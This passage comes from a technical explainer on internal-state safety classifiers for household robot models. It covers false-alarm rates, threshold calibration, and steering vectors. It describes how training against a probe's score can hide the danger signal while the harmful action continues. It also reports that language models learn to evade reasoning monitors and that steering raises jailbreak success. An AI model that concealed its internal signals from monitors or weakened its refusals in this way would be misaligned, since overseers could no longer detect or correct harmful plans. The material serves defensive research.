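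Karne and Balaji suggest a guard that reasons about consequences. This would help when the instruction mentions a dog that eats from the bowl, because the guard could infer the harm from the instruction, but not when the harm depends on an allergy the robot has no information about.

The only real remedy is to give the system the missing fact. It could record household members' allergies, record that someone poured bleach into the mug an hour ago, or ask who the sandwich is for. A planner that talks to people is better able to do this than the VLA, so the safety check may belong with the planner.

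Before collecting more labels, it's worth checking whether people can identify the danger from the same images and instruction. If they can, the network may have discarded the information or the probe may be poor. If they can't, the inputs are probably insufficient. Many cases fall in between. On the 40 instructions that Karne and Balaji's annotators labeled in common, their agreement had a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the stories evidently leave the speaker's intent unclear, and that uncertainty carries over to a classifier trained on the labels.

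A gap in the list of hazards, as in SAFE-Dict's dictionary, is easier to fix, because someone only has to add an entry.

### When harmful requests are rare

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms if almost every request is harmless. Suppose a fleet of household robots receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier has a false-positive rate of 1%. It will wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless requests. The number of harmful ones it catches depends on its recall:

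| Recall | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, as with the π0.5 probe on implied harm | 1.2 | 100 | 1 in 84 |
| 90% | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |

The general formula, with $q$ for the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{q\,r}{q\,r + (1-q)\,f}.$$

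When $q$ is one in a thousand, improving recall does little to raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even with perfect recall, only one alarm in 11 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. This calculation assumes that each request is checked only once, not at every step of a movement.

Nobody can set a threshold that precisely with a few dozen harmless examples. Take a probe whose threshold sits just above the highest score among $n$ harmless requests. If those requests are typical of what the robot will meet, the chance that the true false-positive rate is greater than $p$ is

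$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $n = 45$, about the number Karne and Balaji had for each threshold, there is a 64% chance that the true rate is above 1% and a 10% chance that it is above 5%. A rate of 5% means 500 false alarms in the fleet example.

A safety classifier's threshold can depend heavily on a few harmless examples. In one round of Karne and Balaji's tests, the probe on Prismatic had a threshold of 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, because all of its harmless examples scored below that. It then flagged six of the ten harmless controls for the stove task. The text guards had a similar problem when Karne and Balaji set their thresholds on 71 harmless robot instructions. When the threshold let Qwen3Guard flag one of the 71, π0.5 carried out 85% of the tasks with a stated harm without Qwen3Guard flagging them. Letting it flag two cut that to 19%.

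The remedy is to test the classifier on more harmless examples, which is tedious but practical. By the same formula, it takes 299 harmless examples with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 for a rate below 0.01%. Working robots receive harmless requests all day, so developers can collect that many, but the examples need to come from the homes and tasks where the classifier will run.

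A second check on flagged requests also helps. In the fleet example, a classifier with 90% recall flags about 109 requests. If a slower model then confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the others, about eight correct alarms and five false ones remain. The slower model checks only 1% of all requests. These alarm counts assume the two models make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the word "burn", the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

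Language-model developers already use probes as one of several defences. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems for detecting misuse at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and concludes that probes offer good protection for the compute they use and complement other defences. But in Google DeepMind's tests, known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested.

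*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, makes a case for monitoring models' internal activity: newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may reveal less. Anthropic runs monitors in production that draw on tools for translating this activity into text, but its interpretability team considers such tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. The case for reading hidden states is, if anything, stronger for a VLA such as OpenVLA, which writes no reasoning at all. But robot developers have much less experience with internal monitors, which weakens the case for relying on them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood even for the best-studied systems.

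### When the score becomes a training target

If a classifier can detect danger in h, it seems natural to train the robot to lower the classifier's score. The loss would be

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,p(h), \qquad p(h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b).$$

Training can lower this score by making the network stop planning the harmful act, or by changing the part of $h$ that the classifier reads while the plan stays the same. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two, because the gradient of the penalty with respect to $h$ is $\lambda\,p(1-p)\,w$. Gradient descent therefore moves $h$ along $-w$, regardless of how that affects the robot's movement.

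Suppose $h$ has two numbers. The classifier uses only the first, with $p = \sigma(3(h_1 - 1))$, and the action head uses only the second. The cat request produces $h = (2, 2)$, so $p$ is 0.95. Training can move $h$ to $(0, 2)$, which lowers $p$ to 0.05. The second number is still 2, so the robot still turns on the stove.

Ordinary robot data makes this outcome more likely. If the training target for the harmful request is still the usual turn of the knob, stopping the act raises the task loss, but hiding the signal does not. Training examples in which the arm withdraws or holds still would remove the conflict, because safe behaviour would then lower both losses.

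Developers can detect the problem with a held-out classifier, which they train separately and never use in the loss. If the first classifier's score falls during training and the held-out one's doesn't, the network has probably learned only to lower the first classifier's score. In the example, a held-out classifier that reads the second number would still score the cat request 0.95.

A held-out classifier is useful only if it differs enough from the one used in training. Two linear probes trained on the same layer and the same examples will have nearly the same weight vector $w$, so training against one lowers the score of the other. A better held-out classifier reads another layer, is trained on other examples or uses the robot's movements. It also becomes less useful if developers keep consulting it. Someone who trains 20 versions of a robot model and releases the one with the best held-out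 score is optimizing for that score too.

Luo and colleagues included an outside judge's verdicts in the reward when training language models, so the judge wasn't held out from training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls the general problem "Goodharting", after the rule that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, and treats it as something to assess in training. Research covered in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* also found that language models can come to evade monitors of their written reasoning.

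### When engineers edit along a direction

A direction that separates harmful from harmless hidden states also looks like a convenient handle for changing behaviour. A steering vector is the simplest such edit. Engineers average h over examples with a behaviour, subtract the average over examples without it, and add the difference $v$ to the hidden state, multiplied by a strength $m$:

$$h' = h + m\,v.$$

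Steering results vary a great deal from one input to the next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat to find out why. Steering worked more reliably when the individual differences behind the average pointed the same way. For example, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ point in nearly the same direction as their average, $(1, 0)$, whereas $(0.2, 1)$ and $(0.2, -1)$ point in very different directions from theirs, $(0.2, 0)$. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of hidden states were well separated along $v$. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. Engineers can check both conditions before steering, which is much safer than discovering a failure while the robot arm is moving.

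Steering towards one behaviour can also weaken another. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six language models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness, then sent them harmful requests. Depending on the trait, attack success rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The angle between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the effect better than the name of the trait did. Under one common jailbreak, this angle explained at least 85% of the variation in the five larger models, but almost none in the smallest.

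The obvious fix, subtracting the part of $v$ that lies along the refusal direction, reduced the change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% on average in the larger models. One reason could be that refusal depends on several directions. Suppose the known refusal direction is $(0, 1)$ and the steering vector $v$ is $(3, -1)$. Removing the overlap leaves $(3, 0)$. But if refusal also depends on the direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the inner product with that direction only changes from −2.6 to −1.8, so the remaining vector still suppresses refusal. Later layers can also rebuild what the edit removed.

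Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learn which direction to remove. Their method, CAST, searches for a unit vector $\hat r$ and uses

$$v^{*} = v - (\hat r^{\top} v)\,\hat r.$$

The search is meant to keep refusals of harmful prompts at least as likely as in the unsteered model. Its constraints are that the steered behaviour must stay close to what $v$ produced and that refusals of harmless prompts must not become more likely. The table gives attack success averaged over three steered behaviours and seven attack settings, three of which used attacks that were not in the search.

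| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | Known refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The intended change in behaviour was, on average, 88% to 113% of its original size. False refusals hardly changed on ordinary prompts, but they rose by up to about four percentage points on harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with ordinary steering.

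Much of an edit's safety cost can be separated from its purpose, but only with both constraints in place. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints in a test on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the steered behaviour reversed. In a test on the smaller Qwen model, removing two directions instead of one cut the intended effect by more than half. The harmful and useful parts of a steering vector lie close together, and the search needs an exact specification of what to preserve.

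CAST can't be applied to most VLAs in its current form, because it measures safety by the probability of words such as "I" and "cannot" at the start of a reply. A robot version would have to measure movements. For example, if engineers trained an arm to stay still when asked to burn the cat, and later added a steering vector to make it move faster, they would need to test it again with the vector on. They would check that the arm still doesn't move when asked to burn the cat, and that it still lights the stove when asked to cook dinner.
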